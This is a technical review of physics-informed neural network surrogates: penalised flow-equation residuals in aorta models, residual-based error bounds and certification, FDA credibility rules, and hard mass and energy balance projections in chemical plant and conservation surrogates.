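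Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, found a larger trade-off when predicting where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Their model adds together a curve for each input and a surface for each pair of inputs, so an engineer can inspect and edit each curve. In one curve, very shallow groundwater made sliding less likely, when it should make sliding more likely. Only 21 training sites had groundwater within 0.7 m of the surface, and two of them had slid.

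Hsiao and colleagues replaced the parts of the curves that contradicted soil mechanics, which reduced accuracy by 4–5%. The original model had classified 80% of the test sites correctly.

The reason for the loss of accuracy matters more than its size. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a factor missing from their data, such as soil type, kept those sites from sliding. The law about groundwater holds when the soil is the same, but the model had no data on soil. In that case, enforcing a correct law makes predictions worse for the sites in the data, and possibly better for new sites with different soil. A simulated database avoids most of this problem because the simulation has no unrecorded factors. That may be why the fire penalties reduced accuracy so little.

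A model with exact monotonicity still needs a large safety margin. In *Phys-MAIN*, Wakjira and Goshu (2026) use 510 physical tests to predict the load at which beams of very strong, fibre-reinforced concrete fail in shear. Their model also adds up curves, and it makes each curve monotone by averaging neighbouring values that are in the wrong order, so that 10, 14, 12, 15 becomes 10, 13, 13, 15. Its cross-validated R² was 0.933, and its predictions never moved in the wrong direction when they raised each constrained input by 10%. They do not report the R² of an unconstrained version, so the effect of the constraints on accuracy is unknown.

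Wakjira and Goshu then calculated what share of the predicted strength a designer may rely on while keeping the chance of failure near one in 4,300. The share was 62.5% for beams with both fibres and prestressing, and 48.5% for beams with fibres alone.

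## Penalising violations of the flow equations in models of blood flow

Engineers know the equations that govern blood flow, so a developer can penalise a network for any mismatch with them. They have no simple equation for a beam's fire resistance and can say only which way it should change. In an October 2026 study of the aorta, penalising mismatches with the flow equations did little during ordinary training but helped to correct a network that was already accurate. A small mismatch with the equations does not guarantee a small error in the predicted flow.

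### Pressure drops and wall stress

A doctor who finds a narrowed or bulging aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, has to decide whether to operate. The pressure drop along the vessel is one guide. In coarctation, a narrowing of the aorta, a drop of 20 mmHg or more is a common reason to widen it. Another guide is the wall shear stress, the friction of the blood along the vessel wall. Romor, Schussnig and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling*, note its critical role in aneurysms (bulges that can burst) and dissections (tears in the wall). Designers of stents, heart valves and blood pumps also need to know the wall shear stress, because strong shear damages blood cells and slow flow along a surface promotes clots.

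Wall shear stress is hard to predict because it depends on how steeply the velocity rises from zero at the wall:

τ = μ ∂u/∂n

Here μ is the viscosity, about 0.0035 Pa·s for blood, and n is the distance from the wall. If a surrogate's velocity is wrong by 5 cm/s at a point 0.5 mm from the wall, the slope changes by 100 per second and the stress by 0.35 Pa, when the stress in healthy arteries is typically 1 to 2 Pa. Nobody would notice that velocity error in a picture of the flow in an aorta where blood moves at 1 m/s. The vessel's shape matters as much. In a straight tube of radius r with steady flow, the stress at a given flow rate is proportional to 1/r³, so a radius 10% smaller raises it by 37%.

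Simulations can calculate these quantities, but comparing several operations or allowing for uncertain measurements takes many runs, which is why developers want a surrogate.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small volume of fluid:

ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure and ρ the density. The left side is mass times acceleration. Blood accelerates when the flow at a fixed point changes (∂u/∂t), and when it moves to a place where the flow is faster or slower (u·∇u). The right side is the pressure force plus the friction between neighbouring layers of blood.

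The second equation states that as much blood leaves any small volume as enters it:

∇·u = 0

Together these are the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations. The term u·∇u multiplies the velocity by its own gradient, so doubling the inflow does not double the flow everywhere. Romor and colleagues also let the viscosity fall as the blood shears faster, as it does in reality. A solver also needs boundary conditions to get a definite answer, such as the velocity at the inlet, zero velocity at a rigid wall and a relation between pressure and flow at each outlet.

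### From the equations to a loss

Suppose a network takes a position x and a time t and returns the velocity and pressure there. The network is a formula, so a program can differentiate it exactly and insert the results into the two equations. What remains is the equation residual:

r₁ = ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) + ∇p − μ∇²u  and  r₂ = ∇·u

Ideally, a developer would minimise the error on the data while requiring both residuals to be zero everywhere. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, explain that this constrained problem is often too difficult to solve, so developers turn the requirement into a penalty. They cannot evaluate the penalty at infinitely many points either, so they average it over M sampled ones, called collocation points:

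L = (1/N) Σᵢ |u(xᵢ,tᵢ) − uᵢ|² + β (1/M) Σⱼ (|r₁(xⱼ,tⱼ)|² + |r₂(xⱼ,tⱼ)|²)

The first sum compares the prediction with N known velocities, including those at the boundary. The second needs no measurements and is weighted by β. Because the two residuals have different units, developers usually rescale all quantities first.

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis introduced networks with this loss, called physics-informed neural networks, in a 2019 paper, although Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis had already trained small networks on differential equations in 1998. Given the initial and boundary conditions, such a network can solve the equations without simulated examples. But it describes the flow in only one vessel, so the network has to be retrained for each new patient. A surrogate for many patients takes the shape of the vessel as an input and usually learns from simulations, with the residual as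 an extra term in the loss.

### Training on synthetic aortas

Romor and colleagues built a surrogate of the second kind. They started from 5,000 artificial aortas in SynthAorta, a dataset built by drawing measurable dimensions at random from realistic ranges. They simulated the flow in each and discarded runs that failed, looked unphysical or had a pressure drop above 5 mmHg. That left 4,560 aortas for training and 100 for testing. The 5 mmHg limit suits a dataset of healthy vessels, but it removes the severe narrowings for which a doctor would want a prediction.

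The team compared two networks that predict the flow at the moment the heart pumps hardest. One passes information between neighbouring mesh points and has 4.4 million weights. The other is a transformer with 22 million. Both receive the vessel's shape and the velocity on its boundary, including the outlets. The outlet velocities come from the simulation, so for a new patient someone would have to measure or estimate them. Separate networks then compute pressure and wall stress from the velocity.

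On the test aortas, the average error was about 2.5% for velocity and about 2% for both pressure and wall stress. The worst errors were about 20% for velocity, 100% for pressure and 10.5% for wall stress. Velocity errors were largest where the descending aorta narrows.

The 2% figure for wall stress measures agreement with the training simulations, whose own wall stress values are inaccurate. The team used a fairly coarse mesh to save time. On the aorta for which they give detailed figures, the average wall stress differed by 27% from the result on a much finer mesh. They acknowledge that reasonably accurate wall stress would need a finer mesh.

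### What the penalty compares

Romor and colleagues penalise the residual in its weak form, which finite-element solvers also use. A solver multiplies the equation by a test function v that differs from zero only around one mesh point, then integrates. This gives a weighted average of the residual near each mesh point. Integration by parts moves one derivative from u to v, so the velocity needs only first derivatives. That suits a prediction made of straight pieces between mesh points, which has no useful second derivative. For the first equation, the terms that depend on velocity are

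R(u; v) = ∫ [(u·∇u)·v + 2ν ∇ˢu : ∇v] dx

where ν is viscosity divided by density and ∇ˢu is the rate at which the fluid deforms. A similar integral averages ∇·u.

The velocity network predicts a single moment and no pressure, so it cannot supply the terms for pressure and change over time. The team takes them from the reference simulation and combines them into a fixed vector b. The penalty is then

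‖R(u) − b‖²/‖b‖²

With the team's definition of b, the pressure cancels and b equals R evaluated at the simulated velocity. So apart from the mass-conservation term, this penalty measures the distance from the reference simulation, as the ordinary loss does, but in forces instead of velocities. It gives more weight to errors in the slope of the velocity, which the ordinary loss can miss. But it also carries over the errors of the coarse mesh, and calculating it for a vessel requires simulating the flow first.

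### What the penalty changed

The team first tested the penalty alone on a single aorta. Adjusting the velocities to minimise the residual, without fitting them directly to the simulated velocities, brought them within 2% of the simulation.

Adding the penalty throughout training improved accuracy slightly with 50 training aortas and made almost no difference with 500. It also made each training step take three to five times as long.

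Fine-tuning with the penalty gave a better result. The team froze the best network trained on all 4,560 aortas, then trained a small second network to correct its velocities, using only the penalty. After 10 passes through the data, the error was lower than after 100 passes of fine-tuning without the penalty. Romor and colleagues conclude that the residual can efficiently correct physical inconsistencies that remain after training on data. Although it made a tenth as many passes, the run with the penalty took 12.4 hours, compared with 14.8 hours for the run without it. Judging by the reported time per step, the run with the penalty took about 42,000 steps and the other about 91,000.

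Across the test aortas, large residuals generally coincided with large velocity errors. The team therefore proposes the residual as an error estimate, but computing it currently requires the simulation that would give the error directly. High residuals were also a poor guide to which aortas to simulate next. The team added training cases in three rounds, and of eight selection rules, only picking the cases with the largest relative residual error made the network worse every time.

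The main network failed on aortas from outside the dataset. Its median velocity error was 69% on shapes modelled on coarctation patients and 183% on aortas from a public repository of patient anatomies. Predicting zero velocity everywhere would give an error of 100%. The team blames the limited range of training shapes. As a next step, they suggest a network that predicts pressure and the whole heartbeat, which would allow a complete residual on vessels nobody has simulated. Such a residual would still be only a soft constraint, unlike the exact balances engineers can impose on models of chemical plants.

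### A small residual and a large error

A complete residual would still not measure the error in the flow. The equation u′ = λu, where λ is a constant growth rate, shows why. Suppose an approximation v starts from the correct value but satisfies v′ = λv + 0.01, so its residual is 0.01 at all times. Subtracting the two equations gives an equation for the error d = v − u:

d′ = λd + 0.01, with d(0) = 0

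Its solution is

d(t) = 0.01 · (exp(λt) − 1)/λ

The same residual leads to an error at time 1 of about 0.29 for λ = 5 but about 0.002 for λ = −5, because the equation amplifies small errors in the first case and damps them in the second. By time 2, the first error has grown to 44, while the second is still 0.002. In blood flow, friction damps some disturbances, but others grow, such as those in the jet behind a narrowing.

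These are absolute errors. If u starts at 1, it reaches 148 at time 1 in the first case and falls to 0.0067 in the second, so the relative errors are 0.2% and 29%. The second case therefore has the larger relative error, although its absolute error is smaller. An engineer has to decide which kind of error matters before setting a tolerance for the residual.

If the equation is simple enough, mathematicians can turn a residual into a guaranteed limit on the error. Liu, Huang and Protopapas (2023), in *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, do this for most linear ordinary differential equations, using only the structure of the equation and the residual. Such limits typically have the form

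largest error ≤ C · (largest residual) + (boundary error)

where the stability constant C depends on the equation and the region. For −u″ = a on an interval of length ℓ with fixed end values, C is ℓ²/8.

The limit can be far higher than the actual error. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, calculated it for several trained networks. For the equation above, the guaranteed limit was 0.016 and the actual error 0.003. For the Helmholtz equation, which describes vibrations, the limit was 18 and the actual error 0.0007. Hsiang et al. had chosen a Helmholtz case close to resonance, where a residual of the wrong shape would cause a huge error. The network's residual apparently did not have that shape, but the formula has to allow for the worst case.

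### Networks that satisfy the equations only at the sampled points

The formula also needs the largest residual anywhere in the region, whereas training reduces only the average at the collocation points.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed in 2021 how badly this training can fail. They tested the convection equation

∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = 0

which carries a pattern along at speed c without changing its shape. Its exact solution is a shifted copy of the starting pattern, yet for speeds above 10 the networks' relative error reached almost 100%. On an equation that combines a reaction with diffusion, the error was as high as 93%. The networks were large enough to represent the solutions. The team concluded that the penalty made the loss too difficult to minimise, and that a smaller weight made training easier but gave solutions that violated the equation.

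Two training methods reduced the errors by a factor of 10 to 100. One starts with a low speed and raises it gradually. The other divides the time span into short segments and learns them one after another. Later researchers changed the sampling, the weights and the architecture, or trained with 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, instead attribute the failures to overfitting. They plotted the residual between the collocation points and found that it dipped sharply at each point and was large elsewhere. The training loss was low, but the loss at points not used in training stayed high. They also showed that 64-bit training depends on dense sampling. Others had used it to solve the wave equation with 10,201 points, but it failed with 144.

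Their remedy is to penalise the slope of the residual as well as its size, so that a network cannot satisfy the equation at a point while violating it nearby. With this change, the 144 points were enough. Combined with 64-bit numbers, it cut errors more than tenfold relative to the best earlier methods on four standard test equations, using up to 23 times fewer points. One of the four, the Allen–Cahn equation, did have the optimisation difficulty described in earlier work, and higher precision alone fixed it. So each explanation is probably right for some equations. The tests were much simpler than three-dimensional blood flow.

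A theoretical result supports the remedy. In *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) constructed functions whose residual is exactly zero at every sampled point but close to 1 almost everywhere between them. Adding more points does not rule out such functions, because they can become steeper. They also proved that if training limits how steep the functions can be, the learned function approaches the true solution as the points get denser and the residual at them approaches zero.

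### Bounding the residual over a whole region

Denser sampling can reveal a violation that a sparser sample missed, but only by chance. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) examined a published network for the spread of contaminants in groundwater. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points and 21.09 among a million. The smaller sample could show only that values above 0.0011 probably occupied less than 0.03% of the region.

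Eiras and colleagues' method, ∂-CROWN, proves an upper limit on the residual that holds at every point. It calculates with ranges instead of single values. For example, if u lies between 1 and 2 in some region, and its slope between −1 and 3, then their product lies between −2 and 6. The method carries limits on the network's output and its derivatives through each layer, then combines them into a limit on the residual. To keep these limits tight, it uses sloping straight lines instead of constant values. The final limit is still looser than necessary, because the largest value and the steepest slope may occur in different places. The method therefore splits the region where the limit looks loosest and repeats the calculation on the smaller pieces.

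For the groundwater network, the proven limit was 21.34, close to the sampled maximum of 21.09. The proof took about 28 days on a laptop. For Burgers' equation, a simplified flow equation in one dimension, the network had eight layers of 20 units and took 13 minutes to train but more than three days to certify. Its proven limit was 0.103, while the largest value among a million samples was 0.018.

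Mukherjee and colleagues combined proven residuals with stability constants to bound the error itself. For a two-dimensional version of the equation −u″ = a, the guaranteed bound was 0.0040 and the actual error was 0.0018, which is close enough to be useful. For an oscillator whose equation becomes harder to solve as one parameter rises, the bound grew from about 50 to 190 times the actual error. Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, had already derived a computable error bound and applied it to four equations, including Navier–Stokes.

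Newer methods are much faster. Hsiang and colleagues certify neural operators, networks that turn a whole input function, such as the forces on a fluid, into a whole solution. Each of their residual proofs took less than ten minutes on one data-centre GPU. They also constructed an extreme case that a grid check can miss, in which two inputs agree at every grid point but produce different outputs everywhere.

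Their largest example was a weather model with 572.5 million weights. In 3.6 hours, they proved that its forecast temperature for California at one particular time stayed below 47.24 °C everywhere in the region. This limits an output but doesn't show that the model is physically consistent, since there is no single known equation to check it against.

#### The difficulty with real vessels

These proofs take much more computation in three dimensions. For one two-dimensional problem, Hsiang and colleagues divided the region into 16,384 × 16,384 cells, and the proof took 533 seconds. The same resolution in three dimensions would need 16,384 times as many cells. If each cell took as long to check, the proof would take about 100 days, before adding time as a fourth dimension.

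Each residual proof also covers only one input. For a blood-flow surrogate, that input would be one patient's vessel, which might be enough to plan an operation but not to design a stent for thousands of patients. When Hsiang and colleagues let the input vary, their limits loosened exponentially with the number of layers. For chaotic flows, the stability constant also grows exponentially with time, so even a tight limit on the residual soon gives only a loose limit on the error.

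*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) suggests a more modest target. It bounds the distance between a prediction and the solution a finite-element solver would compute from the discretised equations, and treats the solver's own error separately. This would suit surrogates that predict values on a mesh, but the 27% difference in wall stress shows that the solver's error can be the larger of the two.

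Rounding errors are another gap, which Hsiang and colleagues leave to future work. *Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) uses interval arithmetic to obtain bounds that a computer can verify, but demonstrates them only on ordinary differential equations.

### Credibility rules for medical devices

Manufacturers who use simulations to support an application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have to show that the model is good enough for the decision at hand. The FDA's final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), explains how. According to Mezher's *Computational modeling and simulation* (2022), the draft guidance had nine steps and drew heavily on V&V 40, a standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

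Under V&V 40, a manufacturer first states the question the model should help answer and its context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence there will be. The manufacturer then assesses the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A surrogate that shortlists stent designs for bench tests carries much less risk than one that alone determines whether a patient needs surgery.

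V&V 40 requires stronger evidence when the risk is higher. The evidence must cover whether the software solves its equations correctly, how large the numerical error is, how well predictions match experiments, and whether those experiments resemble the intended use. A manufacturer that wanted to use the aorta surrogate's wall stress would have trouble providing most of this evidence, even if the residual were small. The mesh error is large, the errors on unfamiliar anatomies are larger still, and Romor and colleagues leave comparison with clinical measurements to future work.

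The FDA's guidance covers physics-based models but not standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. It would therefore apply to the simulations used to train a surrogate, but probably not to the trained network, even if its loss includes the Navier–Stokes equations.

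## Making mass and energy balances hold exactly in chemical plants

A chemical plant's mass balance is often linear in the quantities a surrogate predicts, so a short calculation after the network's last layer can make the balance hold for every input, to within rounding error. The penalties used for blood flow only make violations smaller. Energy balances and reaction rates are usually nonlinear and need more elaborate corrections. None of these corrections helps if the balance omits material or energy that enters or leaves the plant.

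### How a small imbalance misleads a design

Engineers often model a plant as a chain of reactors, separators and other units, with one surrogate model for each. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (Chen, Constante Flores and Li, 2024) points out that errors in the streams between units can spread and grow, so an imbalance that is negligible in one unit can become unacceptable once several surrogates are connected.

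Recycling amplifies such errors. Suppose the feed brings in 1 kg/h of an inert gas, and the plant returns its unreacted gas to the reactor after bleeding off 1% of it. The inert gas builds up until 100 kg/h circulates, when the 1% bled off equals the amount coming in. If the separator's surrogate loses another 1% on every pass, the model predicts only about 50 kg/h. An engineer who relied on that prediction would choose a separator and a compressor that are too small.

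The required size of a relief system, which vents gas before a vessel bursts, depends on a small difference between large flows. If 100 kg/min enters a vessel and 98 kg/min leaves, 2 kg/min accumulates. A surrogate model that loses 1 kg/min of mass in its calculations predicts half the true accumulation, and a relief valve sized from that prediction would have half the necessary capacity.

A reactor surrogate can also make inconsistent predictions. If it predicts 100 units of product but only 95 units of reactant consumed, an engineer who calculates the heat to remove from the product figure will get an answer about 5% higher than from the reactant figure.

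### Moving a prediction to the nearest balanced one

The balances can be written as Ay = b, where y lists the predicted flows, each row of A holds the coefficients of one balance, and b contains known quantities such as the feed. The network's raw prediction ŷ generally violates these balances. Projection replaces ŷ with the closest y that satisfies them, found by minimising ½|y − ŷ|² subject to Ay = b.

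At the minimum, a vector of multipliers λ exists such that

y − ŷ + Aᵀλ = 0

so y = ŷ − Aᵀλ. Inserting this into Ay = b gives AAᵀλ = Aŷ − b. Solving for λ and substituting back gives the projected prediction:

y* = ŷ − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Aŷ − b)

The inverse exists if no balance is a linear combination of the others. The matrices do not depend on the input, so a program can calculate them once and add them to the network as fixed layers.

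A surrogate model of a separator with a feed of 100 might predict outflows of 62 and 41, which exceed the feed by 3. The balance is y₁ + y₂ = 100, so the constraint matrix is A = (1 1) and AAᵀ = 2. Projection therefore subtracts half of the excess from each stream, which gives 60.5 and 39.5.

If the true outflows are 62 and 38, projection reduces the prediction's distance from the truth from 3 to 2.12. When the truth satisfies the balance, the raw prediction, the projected prediction and the truth form a right-angled triangle (here 9 = 4.5 + 4.5), so projection never increases the total distance. But it can make the prediction for a single stream worse. Here, the first prediction was exactly right and is now 1.5 too low, which would be unsafe if that stream carried a toxic by-product to a scrubber.

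Completion is a simpler alternative in which the network predicts some of the outputs and the rest are calculated from the balance. Here, predicting 62 for the first stream leaves 100 − 62 = 38 for the second, and both values happen to be exactly right. Predicting 41 for the second stream instead leaves 59 for the first, which puts the pair at a Euclidean distance of 4.24 from the true values. Completion therefore depends on knowing which outputs the network predicts well.

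An engineer with that knowledge can also use it to weight the projection. Plant engineers have long corrected flow meter readings this way, making larger corrections for less reliable meters, and call it data reconciliation. If the errors in the second stream have nine times the variance of those in the first, the weighted projection gives 61.7 and 38.3. A projection with no explicit weights still weights the variables implicitly, through their units. Chen and colleagues divide each variable by its largest value before projecting, so variables with a large range receive more of the correction.

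Projecting predicted flows onto a balance can make some of them negative. For example, if two flows must sum to 100, projection changes raw predictions of 1 and 102 to −0.5 and 100.5. These values satisfy the balance, but the negative flow is physically impossible.

### Training with the projection in place

Chen and colleagues call their network KKT-hPINN, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the general form of the equations solved above. They tested it on simulations of a reactor that makes ethylbenzene, a pair of distillation columns and a plant that makes two ethers from alcohols. The table gives the errors they reported for the columns and the ether plant, in thousandths of each variable's largest value and averaged over ten training runs.

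| Network | Error, ether plant | Error, distillation | Typical imbalance, ether plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.04 | 4.29 | 10⁻³ |
| Projection added after training | 1.02 | 4.28 | not reported |
| Penalty for imbalance | 4.20 | 15.55 | 10⁻³ |
| Projection during training | 0.77 | 3.50 | 10⁻⁷ |

Projection after training barely improves accuracy. The ether plant has five outputs and one balance, so projection removes the error in only one direction out of five. If the errors were equally large in every direction, this would lower the total error by about 11%. It fell by only about 2%, so most of the error must have been in directions that do not affect the balance. Including the projection during training achieves more because training then fits the weights to the corrected prediction. This improved even the outputs that do not appear in the balance. But the advantage depends on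 the amount of data. For the distillation columns, it almost disappeared when the team trained on 80% of the roughly 5,000 samples.

The penalised network is a weak baseline. Its errors are about four times those of an ordinary network, which suggests that the penalty weight was badly chosen. Chen and colleagues themselves stress how much the results depend on this weight.

The constraints in these "physics-informed" networks also cover only part of the physics. The ether plant's only balance is for total mass, so the network could predict more dimethyl ether in a product stream than the stream's total flow. For the distillation columns, the network predicts four heating and cooling duties without any energy balance.

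### Energy balances and other nonlinear laws

A stream carries heat in proportion to its flow multiplied by its temperature. If a surrogate predicts both, the energy balance contains a product of two outputs, and the projection formula no longer applies directly. The usual remedy is to approximate the nonlinear balance with a linear one, project onto that, and repeat.

Suppose a scaled flow y₁ and temperature y₂ must satisfy y₁y₂ = 1, and the network predicts 1.2 and 1.0, violating the constraint by 0.2. Near this point, the product changes by about 1.0 per unit of y₁ and 1.2 per unit of y₂. Projecting the prediction onto the linearized constraint gives 1.118 and 0.902, whose product is 1.008. Linearizing and projecting again reduces the violation from 0.008 to about 0.000015.

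*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) uses up to 30 such steps and also handles inequalities, for example that a flow must not be negative. On a made-up nonlinear function, its average violation was 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.12 for a penalised network and 9.1 for an ordinary one. When a law is curved, however, the method may find a point that satisfies it but isn't the nearest one that does. *ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) repeats the projection until the violation falls below a chosen tolerance or it reaches a maximum number of steps. During training, it discards any projection that makes the prediction worse.

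#### Calculating the projections in advance

*PL-KKT-hPINN* (Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher, 2026) avoids repeated steps by dividing the range of the inputs into regions and choosing a training example near the middle of each. Around that example, it approximates the nonlinear law g(x, y) = 0 by a linear one and calculates the projection matrices for the linear law. For a new input, the program finds its region and applies that region's projection once.

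The result satisfies the linear approximation exactly, so the remaining violation of the true law is the approximation error. Engineers can estimate this error in advance and reduce it by using more regions.

The team tested the method on a simulated reactor in which A + 2B ⇌ C. One of the two laws they enforced is the balance for A:

C_A0 − C_A − k_f C_A C_B² τ + k_r C_C τ = 0

Here C_A0 is the concentration of A in the feed, the other C's are concentrations in the reactor, τ is the time the liquid spends there, and k_f and k_r are the forward and reverse rate constants. With 150 samples and 30 regions, the violation was several orders of magnitude lower than an ordinary network's, and the prediction error was almost the same. The violation was larger when temperature also varied, because the rate constants rise steeply with temperature. With only two regions, the predictions became much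 worse.

Mohammadi and colleagues tried 30 penalty weights before comparing their network with a penalised one, which makes their test fairer than Chen and colleagues' test. All the networks were about equally accurate, but the penalty reduced the violation only modestly. Tuning the penalty apparently closes the gap in accuracy but leaves most of the gap in consistency.

The time per prediction grows in proportion to the number of regions. Predictions are fast with one or two inputs, but the distillation surrogate of Chen and colleagues has five, and dividing each into 30 intervals would make 24 million regions. The prediction can also jump at the border between two regions, which could mislead a gradient-based optimiser.

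#### Damped steps

HardNet++ repeats its corrections but makes each one smaller. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, use the update

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(yₖ)

where r is the violation, J contains the slopes of the constraints and ε is the damping. Setting ε to zero recovers the undamped step. Without damping, a correction can only slide parallel to the boundaries of inequalities that the prediction already satisfies, and it may get stuck before reaching the others. Damping lets it move slightly towards those boundaries. It also keeps the matrix invertible when constraints overlap. The price is slower convergence. In the example above, ε = 0.3 leaves a violation of 0.028 after the first step instead of 0.008, and each later step removes only about 87% of the rest.

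Goertzen and colleagues prove that each step shrinks the squared constraint violation by at least a fixed factor, so it falls below any chosen tolerance after enough steps. The proof assumes that some prediction satisfies all the constraints, that the constraints are smooth with bounded slopes, that the damping is large enough, and that the steps cannot stall at a point that violates the constraints. An engineer would have to establish that these assumptions hold for each plant model.

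The test was a vehicle steering around an obstacle, not a chemical process. After 500 steps, the average violation of the equations of motion was 0.0013, compared with 0.0085 for a penalised network. The worst violation was 0.058, compared with 0.209, a reduction by a factor of less than four. Readers can't tell how closely a "hard" constraint holds unless the developer also reports the tolerance reached.

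| Method | Calculation per prediction | What holds | Remaining violation in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One fixed projection | Linear balances, exactly | About 10⁻⁷ (rounding) |
| Iftakher and colleagues | Up to 30 steps | Nonlinear laws, if the steps converge | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ on a made-up function |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | One projection per region, then a selection | A linear approximation of the law | Equal to the approximation error |
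| Goertzen and colleagues | 500 damped steps | Nonlinear laws in the limit, under the stated conditions | 0.0013 on average, 0.058 at worst |

Mohammadi and colleagues plot their running times but quote no figures, and Goertzen and colleagues do not report any.

### Hard and soft conservation compared

The difference between hard and soft constraints grows when a model uses its own predictions as inputs. In *Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics*, Yadav, Pandey and colleagues (2026) simulated a mixture of two substances that separates into patches. Their network advances the pattern by one time unit, and they applied it up to about 2,000 times in a row. After each step, the hard-constrained version adds the same number to every grid point to keep the overall composition fixed. This correction is the projection formula with a row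 of ones for A.

The version trained with a penalty instead of a hard constraint drifted from a 50:50 mixture to about 47.5:52.5. Its R² fell almost to zero, while that of the hard-constrained version stayed above 0.8. Testing single steps would hardly have revealed the problem. The measure of composition drifted by 0.05 in total, or about 0.000025 per step, and an error of that size, once squared, adds less than a billionth to the training loss. A squared penalty does almost nothing to prevent violations this small, but they add up if they are all in the same direction.

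Yadav and colleagues conclude that the hard constraint is essential for long-term stability. They report only one penalty weight, however, so their evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. The drift also cannot directly explain the lost accuracy. The pattern's values lie mostly near −1 and +1, so a uniform shift of 0.05 would lower R² by well under 0.01. The patches must have ended up in the wrong places, either because the altered composition changed how they grew or because the second network was worse in other ways.

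Projection corrects the total mass but not where the mass goes. *FluxNet* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to predict how much moves from each grid cell to its neighbours. Whatever leaves one cell enters another, so the total cannot change. To keep a quantity such as water depth positive, the network predicts the fraction of each cell's contents that leaves, which is always below 1. The table shows average errors in water depth, in thousandths, for shallow-water simulations twice as long as those used in training.

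| Method | Convolutional network | Fourier network |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 72.8 | 5.93 |
| Penalty for lost mass | 24.9 | 11.6 |
| Projection after each step | 9.41 | 5.47 |
| Transport between cells | 1.75 | 1.37 |

The penalty helped one type of network and doubled the error of the other. Transport between cells worked best for both, but Lan and colleagues also built in knowledge of how moving water carries momentum, so conservation of mass alone does not explain the gain. In a simpler test, a version that allowed both positive and negative transfers conserved mass as exactly as the best version but had 12 times its error. When a quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, such as traffic density, the method does not strictly guarantee that values stay within both. In one test, 0.6% of the values broke a limit, typically by about 0.001.

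A surrogate model with a low test error can also violate energy conservation. In *Physics-constrained neural networks for surrogate modeling of lossless periodic structures*, Prehn and Jung (2026) trained surrogates for the fine gratings that guide light through augmented-reality glasses. If a grating absorbs nothing, the outgoing light must carry as much energy as the incoming light. This constraint is nonlinear, but a network's output can be projected onto it exactly in one step. The networks had similar mean squared errors with and without the projection, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, but their energy errors were about 10⁻⁶ with it and 10⁻² without it.

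Light that gained 1% in energy at every grating through model error would double in intensity after 70 of them. Prehn and Jung warn that an optimiser may favour designs with such gains. This is plausible because optimisers select for such errors, but Prehn and Jung report no optimisation with the unconstrained network that would show it.

### Cost and rigidity

The main practical objections concern nonlinear laws. Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2025), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning*, compared several methods on six standard mechanical and biological systems. For a mass on a spring, a penalised network trained in 5.2 seconds, while one with a thorough projection at every time step took more than 2.7 hours. On two of the systems, some projected models failed and returned no valid numbers. An approximate projection that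 needed less computation kept average violations near 10⁻⁷, but it was among the methods that failed.

Linear mass balances avoid these drawbacks because projection takes one small matrix calculation. For nonlinear laws, the drawbacks are easier to justify in a design study that trains a model once than in a plant that retrains its model every week. Spotorno and colleagues suggest falling back on a penalty where the projection becomes unstable.

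The effect of rigidity on accuracy is harder to assess. On three of the six systems, the penalised network was more accurate than the team's projected model. But the projected model also had part of the physics written into its architecture, so the constraint may not be the cause. A closer comparison, on a rotating rigid body, used the same partly physical model throughout, and only the penalty reduced accuracy. The average error was 0.024 without a constraint, 0.090 with a penalty and 0.019 with projection.

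### Enforcing a wrong balance

A plant conserves mass, but a balance also assumes that the engineer has listed every stream and written the equation correctly. A hard constraint enforces those assumptions as strictly as it enforces conservation.

Suppose 3 of the 100 units fed to the separator leak out, and the true outflows are 60 and 37. A network trained on measurements from the plant might predict both correctly. Projection then raises them to 61.5 and 38.5 so that they sum to 100. Both predictions are now wrong, and the 3-unit discrepancy that would have revealed the leak is gone.

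Lan and colleagues measured the effect of a similar mistake in traffic modeling. One version of their network conserves cars exactly but treats the road as a ring, so every car that leaves at one end reappears at the other. On a road with open ends, its average density error was 0.072. Adding cells at the ends to let cars in and out reduced the error to 0.0012 while still conserving cars exactly.

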